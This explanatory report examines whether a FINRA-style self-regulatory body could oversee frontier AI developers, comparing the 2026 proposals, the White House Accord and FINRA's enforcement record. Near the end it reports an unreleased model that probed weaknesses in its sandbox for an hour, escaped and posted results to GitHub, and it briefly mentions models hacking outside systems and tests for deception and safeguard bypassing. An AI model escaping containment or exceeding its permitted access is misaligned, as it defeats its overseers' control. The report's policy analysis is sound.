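# Industry self-regulatory organizations with enforcement power as a check on AI developers

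## What counts as an industry enforcement body

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that an industry funds and partly governs, and that writes and enforces rules for the industry's firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has worked through SROs since 1934. Congress later used the same structure for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. During 2026, Google, Demis Hassabis (head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind) and Trump administration officials all worked on versions of an SRO for frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable.

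Proponents of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) are concerned that frontier developers police themselves. A developer writes its own safety framework, which lists the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a test goes badly. It also judges whether it has followed the framework and can rewrite it when compliance becomes expensive. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives two examples. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School and argues for an AI SRO, blames competition for both. A company that spends longer on testing releases its model later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who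 would have funded its next model.

State law changes this only a little. California requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, and its attorney general can seek penalties, but each company still chooses what its framework contains.

Outsiders have little information about AI companies' models. Companies decide whether to give evaluators access, and they do so under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Insiders may know more and still be overruled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

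### Five tests

SROs differ enormously in strength, so the label alone settles very little. An industry enforcement body, in the sense that matters for frontier AI, is an SRO that passes five tests:

1. It writes rules. The firms follow a common text, specific enough that an outsider could tell a breach from compliance.
2. It binds every relevant firm. No firm can escape the rules by declining to join or by resigning.
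3. It can inspect. Its staff have a right to see records, systems and people, including when the firm would rather they did not.
4. It can punish. A firm that breaks the rules loses something it values, such as money, permission to operate or its standing with insurers and peers.
5. It answers to a government supervisor. A public agency approves the rules, can overturn the penalties, and can act by itself if the private body does not.

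An SRO that passes the fifth test is a supervised SRO, which is what most of the 2026 proposals have in view.

A hypothetical from Thomas helps show why all five matter. Suppose Congress has given legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, currently a voluntary association of AI companies. A developer's new model scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. The Forum's rules then require the developer to run a further set of tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer must add safeguards or not release the model. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose a fine that carries the force of federal law. If the Forum does not act, the supervising agency can sue.

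Without compulsory membership, the developer could leave the Forum as soon as the score comes in. Without inspection, the Forum would have to rely on the score the developer reports, since in this example the developer runs the tests. Without the power to punish, the Forum could only complain. The supervisor matters most when every member would like to release a similar model, because then nobody inside the Forum has much reason to object.

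### Four existing bodies

Four organizations supply most of the relevant experience.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. A firm must join to trade securities for the public, and FINRA can fine it, suspend it or bar it permanently.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC, approves its standards, and can order it to propose a new one.

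US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect and grade their plants. INPO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor, and relies on its ratings and on pressure from other operators.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators formed in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, does similar work across borders. Its main tool is peer review, in which a team mostly from other companies inspects a plant and reports to the operator.

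| Test | FINRA | NERC | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, without legal force | Yes, without legal force |
| Binds every relevant firm | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | In practice: all US nuclear operators belong | In practice: nearly all operators worldwide belong |
| Can inspect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by peer review |
| Can punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Fines | Poor ratings and peer pressure | Little beyond a critical review |
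| Answers to a government supervisor | Yes, the SEC | Yes, FERC | No | No |

Only FINRA and NERC fully qualify. INPO and WANO are still included in the comparison because they come closest to showing how much inspection can achieve without legal penalties. INPO has no supervisor, but a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses and monitors the plants INPO inspects. INPO's record is therefore evidence of how a private inspector works alongside a strong public regulator, which frontier developers do not have.

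### Neighbors that are easy to confuse with it

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade association, coordinates risk management among its members, which as of April 2026 included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI. But members can quit, and no agency reviews what the Forum does. Thomas regards it as an early-stage SRO and proposes that a new federal agency recognize it as a full one. Under that plan, the Forum's people and expertise could stay much the same, but its legal basis would change.

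Technical standards bodies write specifications and leave enforcement to others. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this model, with private bodies drawn mostly from industry drafting the detailed standards and public authorities enforcing the Act. An institution's name is a poor guide to whether it has enforcement power. Hassabis calls his proposed institution a Frontier AI Standards Body, but it would also test models, and companies would eventually have to submit to its review before releasing a model in the United States. These powers would make it much closer to FINRA than to a technical standards body.

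Auditors also inspect companies, which makes them harder to distinguish from enforcement bodies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an audit can go wrong: a developer hires a firm, the two agree on a narrow scope, and the firm issues a favorable report on controls it may have helped design. Customers then read the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may perform them, but the weakness she describes is real enough. The industry funds both auditors and FINRA, but a developer that finds its auditor too strict can hire another one next year, while a broker cannot replace FINRA's examiners.

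Some proposals sit between an auditor and an SRO. Under SB-813, a California bill that was pending when Thomas wrote in April, a state commission would license private verifiers, and AI companies that passed their checks would gain some protection from liability. This is better than letting a company choose an unlicensed auditor, but it still fails the second test because a developer could decline to take part.

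Government agencies are a separate category, though even careful writers blur the line. FINRA is a private corporation with its own board and staff, funded by industry fees, but Kahn (2026) at one point calls it an agency in *A FINRA for AI?*. Kahn also writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with express statutory power to hand authority to SROs and supervise them. FERC's authority over NERC is a counterexample, which matters for AI because Congress would be free to choose a supervisor other than the SEC.

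### The Accord as a hard case

On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The one-page document covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by each company's board. The Accord has several features of an industry enforcement body. Rival companies accepted a common text, the president also signed it, and outside auditors are supposed to check the companies' work. Basu reported it as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation.

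On the first test, the Accord sets general duties, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If those standards are detailed and the same for all signers, the Accord will have something like a rulebook, though still no organization to maintain it.

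It fails the second test more clearly. Signing was voluntary, and not every frontier company signed. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did not, and Kahn wrote in July that its Kimi K3 model almost equaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Accord comes closest to qualifying on inspection. Its text, which appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), requires each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The company picks the auditor, and their contract determines what the auditor can see. Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor.

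The commitments include no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". There is also no supervisor, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but those agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats. None of them is responsible for approving safety rules or reviewing penalties.

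On a strict reading, then, the Accord fails all five tests. Some of its signers would probably not object. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the Accord a start, and its text allows for later "laws or regulations".

### The basic case for and against

One argument for an industry self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that it can borrow developers' employees to help write its rules. A regulator would need details such as what data went into a model and how its developer trained and tested it, and these are trade secrets or known only to employees. An SRO can also act quickly. A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect on publication, with 60 days in which the SEC can reverse it, and a full rewrite often takes a few months. An SRO can also pay more. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million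 a year, which industry can afford but which is far above any government scale. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's and does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In principle, Congress could free an ordinary agency from its usual limits on pay, funding and procedure. Thomas concedes this but replies that Congress has never lifted all of these limits for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly done so for SROs. The most basic argument is that an SRO addresses the competition problem, because if every developer must run the same tests, a careful developer no longer falls behind for running them.

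The argument against such a body is that firms would be judging themselves, since the companies that fund it and fill some of its board seats are the ones it has to punish. The Council on Foreign Relations authors see the closest parallel in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that graded their bonds. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has made a similar complaint about FINRA, accusing it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. AI could make the problem worse, since an SRO for frontier developers might have a dozen members where FINRA has thousands, and each would carry great political weight. Thomas accepts that so small a membership concentrates power, but he thinks a handful of companies would also be easier for the public and the supervisor to watch. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the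 body could disappoint, because its easiest course, if left alone, is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

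## The 2026 proposals for an AI self-regulator and where they stand

Four plans for a supervised SRO appeared between April and July 2026. Thomas published the first on April 29. Google followed on June 25 with a white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), and named its version the frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On July 14 Hassabis, writing under his own name, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. By July 17 the Trump administration also had a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. That plan was not public, but Bloomberg reported it from anonymous sources in a story that Claims Journal also ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

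The timing of the proposals owed much to the government's actions in June. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that testing was voluntary and that the order created no licensing or approval requirement. Within weeks, however, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the order had in effect become a licensing system.

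Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's steps excessive. They therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to the competition problem, to want a regulator, because a known set of tests is easier to plan around than a sudden order from Washington. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised Hassabis's plan within days. Their support carries some weight, but the plan would be voluntary at first.

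| | Thomas (April) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies above set levels of computing power, revenue and research spending | Any company that has developed a frontier model | Any organization whose model reaches set benchmark scores | Leading developers; criteria not public |
| What is tested | Weapons, cyberattack and autonomy risks | First, whether a company follows its own framework; later, its models against common standards | Dangerous capabilities, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards | Unclear |
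| Who pays | Developers, through fees | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Who governs | Member firms and independent directors | Industry representatives and independent directors | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
| Supervisor | A new federal agency | An existing department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government; no agency named | The SEC |
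| If a developer fails or refuses | Suspension of the model, fines, or a bar on operating | No penalty named | At first nothing; later, no US release | Unclear |

### Where the frontier begins

Google would start with models trained using at least 10^26 floating point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Google concedes that this count is both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk. It wants the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to promptly replace the count with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

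Hassabis would use benchmark scores from the start and let the standards body set them, so an organization funded by the industry would decide which companies it regulates. In his July article, Thomas gives this job to the supervisor, because existing members would have an interest in drawing the boundary to suit themselves. He seems right, since a low threshold would burden newcomers and a high one would exempt the members' own cheaper models from testing. Google and Hassabis would also both cover foreign models, which raises separate problems.

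### Tests and audits

Hassabis describes the testing in the most detail. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests, such as those for cyber and biological threats. Other tests would check for signs that a model acting as an agent was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter, dropping any that had become too easy for models.

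At first the body would develop the tests in consultation with the developers. This is probably unavoidable, since they know the models best, but companies would then be helping to write the tests for their own products. To address this, Hassabis wants the body to build enough expertise to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model on the answers. He doesn't say when this would happen.

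Google relies more on audits, but its announcement and its white paper describe them differently. In the announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the new organization would verify "independent, voluntary audits". The white paper describes two stages of audits. Until national benchmarks exist, developers "could" hire auditors each year to check whether they had followed their own published frameworks. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to a deeper audit. The announcement therefore describes the first stage accurately but omits the second. Google gives no date for the second stage and does not firmly commit to it.

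The audits would also be lenient. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers write about their own models. A company could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Some of this is justified, since a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But an auditor limited to these documents would have far less access than a FINRA examiner.

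Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Government testing would continue alongside Google's FARO, and developers would still give national security agencies early access to the models most advanced in sensitive areas.

Both plans focus on a model's release, but a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Thomas's July version would cover internal use by requiring models to pass safety evaluations even if only the developer's own staff used them. Examiners would look at data selection, training and monitoring as well as the finished product.

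### What happens to a developer that refuses

Thomas comes closest to fully explaining how an SRO would enforce its rules. His April plan included suspensions, fines and operating bans, and in July he added a procedure for imposing them. Staff who found a possible violation would first try to reach a settlement in which the developer fixed the problem. If that failed, a formal decision would follow, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose the lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

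Google names no sanction, but it lists existing organizations that it says write and enforce binding rules for their members, including FINRA and NERC. The list also includes the American Medical Association, which is an odd choice because a doctor can practice without joining it. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in July, Walker compared a FARO to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, and to a Good Housekeeping seal of approval (Frazier and Walker, 2026). These are looser models still, because neither can order a product off the market. Google may well intend something stronger, but a company could support everything in Google's paper and still oppose penalties.

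Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first share their models for testing voluntarily, and could decline. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. For a frontier developer, being barred from release is a heavier sanction than most fines. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the testing was good enough or what law would then apply. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough. This power in particular would need government backing, because competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law.

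The Bessent plan would let Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, help set safety standards alongside the AI companies. None of the other plans does this, and it could be an advantage, because a bank has more to lose from a weak cyber standard than from a delayed model. But the Bessent plan is also the hardest to judge. Claims Journal lists the body's tests, its funding and the SEC's exact role as open questions, and Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

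### The government-agency alternatives

OpenAI and Anthropic also published federal frameworks in June, and neither used FINRA as its starting point. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department center that already tests models by agreement with developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the proposed law would require developers to submit the most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

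CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it missed it, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the whole system just by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI does ask for annual outside audits and for "enforceable consequences" when companies break their safety and reporting duties, but it doesn't specify the consequences.

Anthropic prefers a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Under that model, a public agency has the power to refuse approval. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, however, so it differs less from FINRA than it appears to. The contrast with OpenAI's proposal is sharper, because OpenAI's public agency could never stop a release. Hassabis's largely industry-funded body eventually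 could, so whether an institution is public or private is a poor guide to how much power its designers mean to give it.

### From a draft order to the Accord

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That looked possible for a few weeks. Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models, but the order stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The idea had critics close to the president, including David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised Trump. In July, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

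A signed order would still have left the hardest step, which is passing a statute. Thomas argues that a full SRO needs one to make membership compulsory, give its rules legal force and exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust law. He thinks the government could begin without a statute. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the standards CAISI had approved.

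Meanwhile, developers began to organize on their own. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

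By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies plan to call the body the Standards Authority and had originally wanted federal oversight. This is the most concrete recent move toward an SRO, but it drops government oversight, the feature that made FINRA the template. Without a statute, the Standards Authority could not compel a fourth company to join, and it would have no outside supervisor to correct it.

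Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, so he has his own reasons to object. But the usual reply to his complaint, that a government agency would review the rules, does not apply to the companies' September plan, which did not include such a review.

The signers of the September 29 Accord accepted internal controls and outside audits, but the Accord did not create an organization. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways". Trump said the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not name any members. According to Basu, Sacks said the companies were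 now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for following up. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well because he ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported on October 8 that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up an SRO for safety and security standards. The order stalled, but the industry may still have the option of creating an SRO.

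The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks and planned a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and other failures. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

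On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. (The December list includes Elon Musk's SpaceX, whereas September reports had named his AI company, xAI.) By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

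The schedule makes the Accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, but it does less to make the audits useful. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of standards.

### What is binding as of December 6, 2026

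None of the SRO plans is binding. Google's FARO and Hassabis's standards body are proposals, the administration never turned its draft into a signed order, and the Standards Authority is a plan among three companies. The June 2 executive order requires federal agencies to develop ways to measure models' cyber capabilities and to set up a clearinghouse for information on vulnerabilities, but it lets developers refuse testing.

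The new deadlines are as voluntary as the rest of the Accord. Semafor, which first reported the dates, calls the Accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. A company that hired no auditor by December 31 would face embarrassment and White House displeasure, but it would not break the law.

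The government can still hurt developers that displease the White House, using powers that predate any AI regulator. In June, export controls were enough to take Anthropic's best models offline. Developers are therefore under pressure to cooperate, but they cannot look up which conduct will bring a response or how severe it will be, and they have no SRO procedure for contesting it.

Three serious frontier AI bills are pending in Congress, and all would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department rather than an SRO, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines.

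## How FINRA gained the power to inspect and expel brokers

Brokers policed themselves long before any federal law required it. The New York Stock Exchange, in effect a private club, had been fining and expelling members for more than a century when the market crashed in 1929. Senate investigators later documented how insiders had rigged share prices, and in 1934 Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act. The Act created the SEC and required the exchanges to register with it, but they kept the daily work of writing rules and disciplining members.

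Supervised self-regulation looked mild next to a government takeover, which Wall Street had reason to fear in the 1930s. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, starts the story in 1933, when two senators urged President Franklin Roosevelt to more or less nationalize the banks and he refused. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner who wants an SRO for AI, connects that episode to the self-regulation of brokers a little too neatly, since the fights over banks and stock exchanges were separate. Still, the idea of a government takeover of finance was under discussion in those years.

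The 1934 arrangement left out thousands of dealers who traded shares "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and with customers, because no exchange had authority over them. The SEC could police them itself, which would have taken many more staff and branch offices, or the dealers could organize to police themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under SEC supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

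William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned". *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes this line and argues that the government did not hold its power in reserve for long.

In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over SROs, after a failure of self-regulation. In the late 1960s trading had grown faster than brokers could process it by hand. Firms lost track of whose shares they held, and many collapsed or had to merge, although the exchanges were supposed to be watching their finances. The exchanges had also long fixed the commissions their members charged, which suited the members better than the public. The 1975 law widened the range of SRO rules and penalties that the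 SEC must approve or can review. It also let the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules, in the statutory words Thomas quotes.

The NASD and the New York Stock Exchange merged their regulation of member firms in 2007, without a crash to prompt them. Large brokers belonged to both, so they answered to two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. The exchange had also become a publicly traded company, which made it an awkward regulator of its own customers. The NASD, which had already sold its stake in the Nasdaq market after a 1996 scandal over its failure to police dealers there, took over the exchange's role and renamed itself FINRA.

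Frazier calls the long shift of power toward the SEC the "federalization" of self-regulation. *Reforming FINRA* (Burton 2017), a critical report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the result as "neither a true self-regulatory organization nor a government agency". That description is harsh but fair. The industry agreed to police itself to avoid direct regulation, then lost much of its independence when it did the job badly.

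### Robinhood's case, and the stages it skipped

In June 2021 FINRA imposed the largest financial penalty in its history on the brokerage Robinhood Financial. Robinhood settled, so its case did not go through the several later stages that a firm faces if it contests the charges.

A case can begin with a routine examination. FINRA picks firms based on risk and carried out 970 of these examinations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). That is enough to reach about three in ten member firms. A complaint, tip or public failure can also lead to a "cause" examination, and FINRA conducted more than 6,500 cause examinations or investigations that year. Robinhood failed publicly on March 2 and 3, 2020, when its website and app shut down during some of the most volatile trading in decades.

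FINRA Rule 8210 lets staff, without a court order, demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a member firm or anyone registered with it, and inspect and copy the firm's books. FINRA has no subpoena power and relies instead on firms and brokers agreeing to its rules when they join. The law review article *Between Contract and Command* (2026) bases its account of FINRA's powers mainly on this consent and on FINRA's status as a private corporation.

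Refusing a Rule 8210 request for information is an offense in itself, and FINRA can bar someone from the brokerage industry for it. GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2025/25* (2025), which covers one week of decisions, reports that FINRA barred a former brokerage employee for allegedly refusing to hand over information and documents. The rule does not bind outsiders, so a customer, bank or software supplier that never joined FINRA can ignore a request. An AI enforcer whose authority also depended on members' consent would have trouble getting records from a developer's cloud provider or data contractors unless Congress put them under its authority too.

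In Robinhood's case, FINRA found failures across much of the business:

- The firm gave millions of customers false or misleading information, including wrong cash balances. It showed an inaccurate negative balance to one customer who took his own life in June 2020.
- It relied on software, with little human oversight, to decide who could trade options. The software approved thousands of people who did not meet the firm's own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs.
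- It did not reasonably supervise the technology that took and executed orders. Robinhood had a plan for keeping the business running in an emergency, but the plan covered only events at its physical premises, so the firm did not use it during the March outage.
- It failed to report tens of thousands of written customer complaints, mainly because a company policy exempted whole categories that FINRA's rules covered.

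Before filing charges, FINRA staff normally tell a firm what they plan to allege and give it a chance to respond. Many cases settle at that stage, with the firm accepting the findings and giving up its right to a hearing and an appeal. Without admitting or denying the charges, Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. More than $7 million of the restitution went to customers harmed by the misinformation, and more than $5 million went to customers who lost money in the outages.

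If Robinhood had refused to settle, FINRA's enforcement staff would have filed a formal complaint, and a hearing panel would have heard the evidence. The panel consists of a hearing officer, who is a lawyer employed by FINRA, and usually two people with industry experience. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of industry and non-industry members that also maintains the published penalty guidelines.

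The case can then go to the SEC, which can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it. A firm that loses there can go to a federal appeals court. Firms normally don't have to pay a fine until the SEC has decided, but an expulsion normally takes effect before then. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court held that FINRA likely cannot expel a firm through its fast-track procedure until the SEC has reviewed the merits.

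Few SROs have a system like this. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) contrasts FINRA, which writes rules, enforces them and decides disputes on an agency's behalf, with the 48 national securities exchanges, which do only the first two. FINRA therefore hears both a broker's initial case and the first appeal, even though it is also the accuser. Later review by the SEC and the courts makes this arrangement tolerable but lengthens the process.

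In 2025 FINRA penalized Robinhood again, fining Robinhood Financial and a sister company $26 million and ordering $3.75 million in restitution for violations that included failing to respond to warning signs of possible misconduct.

### A year of enforcement

At the end of 2025 FINRA had 3,184 member firms, most of them small, with more than 630,000 registered brokers and other staff. FINRA employed about 3,700 people, more than one per firm, down from about 4,200 a year earlier, before a reorganization that included a voluntary buyout. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses for 2026 at $1.22 billion, about 10 percent below the previous year's budget, and revenue at $1.62 billion, most of it from fees on member firms. FINRA budgets no income from fines, so it does not depend on them to pay its staff.

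The table combines FINRA's 2025 report with earlier years from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Year | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | Restitution ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 | 2 | 2 | $25.2 million |
| 2021 | 269 | 386 | 1 | 3 | $47.0 million |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 | 7 | 3 | $26.2 million |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 | 5 | 4 | $7.5 million |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 | 4 | 4 | $24.0 million |
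| 2025 | 187 | 235 | 1 | 4 | $17.1 million |

FINRA's fines totaled $77.6 million in 2025, up $11.6 million from the year before. Much of the rise came from Robinhood's $26 million, a third of the total. Disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, and fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to ten, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. These counts alone don't show whether brokers behaved better or FINRA scrutinized them less. They also exclude the many investigations that FINRA says it resolves informally.

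FINRA rarely expels firms, although that power gets most of the attention in proposals for a "FINRA for AI". Over the six years in the table, it expelled 20 firms and barred 1,289 people, or about 64 people for every firm. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) examines whether a bar amounts to professional "capital punishment" and finds that in disciplinary cases FINRA has reserved bars mainly for overt dishonesty and harm to investors. FINRA's discipline depends heavily on being able to penalize individuals, and none of the companies' 2026 proposals includes an equivalent.

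### Settled rules and unsettled tests

Much of the case against Robinhood rested on records that an examiner could check, such as whether customers' cash balances were correct and how many complaints never reached FINRA. Brokerage also produces records that no single firm controls, because every trade involves another party. In 2025 FINRA processed an average of 885 billion market events a day.

AI examiners would often have much less evidence to work with. In July 2026, as Kahn reports, OpenAI disclosed that a powerful unreleased model had behaved in ways its existing safety evaluations had not captured. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, and one of them named GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI was running the model in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses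 in the sandbox, broke out and posted the results. An examiner who had checked every evaluation record the week before might have found nothing wrong, because the records would have been accurate even though the evaluations did not test for this behavior.

The most natural objection to copying FINRA is that AI safety standards, unlike brokerage rules, are not settled. Frazier begins his Cato essay from a similar point, writing that "The textbook for AI Policy 101 does not exist." He considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The abstract of his longer paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), adds that they are also poorly placed to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

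Frazier's main argument, though, concerns how broad an AI FINRA's job would be. The body might write the tests, accredit auditors, inspect companies, judge disputes, certify models and impose fines. Each task needs different expertise, and together they would give a private body control over which companies can compete. Frazier expects Washington to respond as it did in 1975, by tightening its supervision until the body is as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on.

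He would split up the work instead. A private evaluator for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for evaluations. Evaluators could compete and audit each other's work. A public agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or review it before it took effect.

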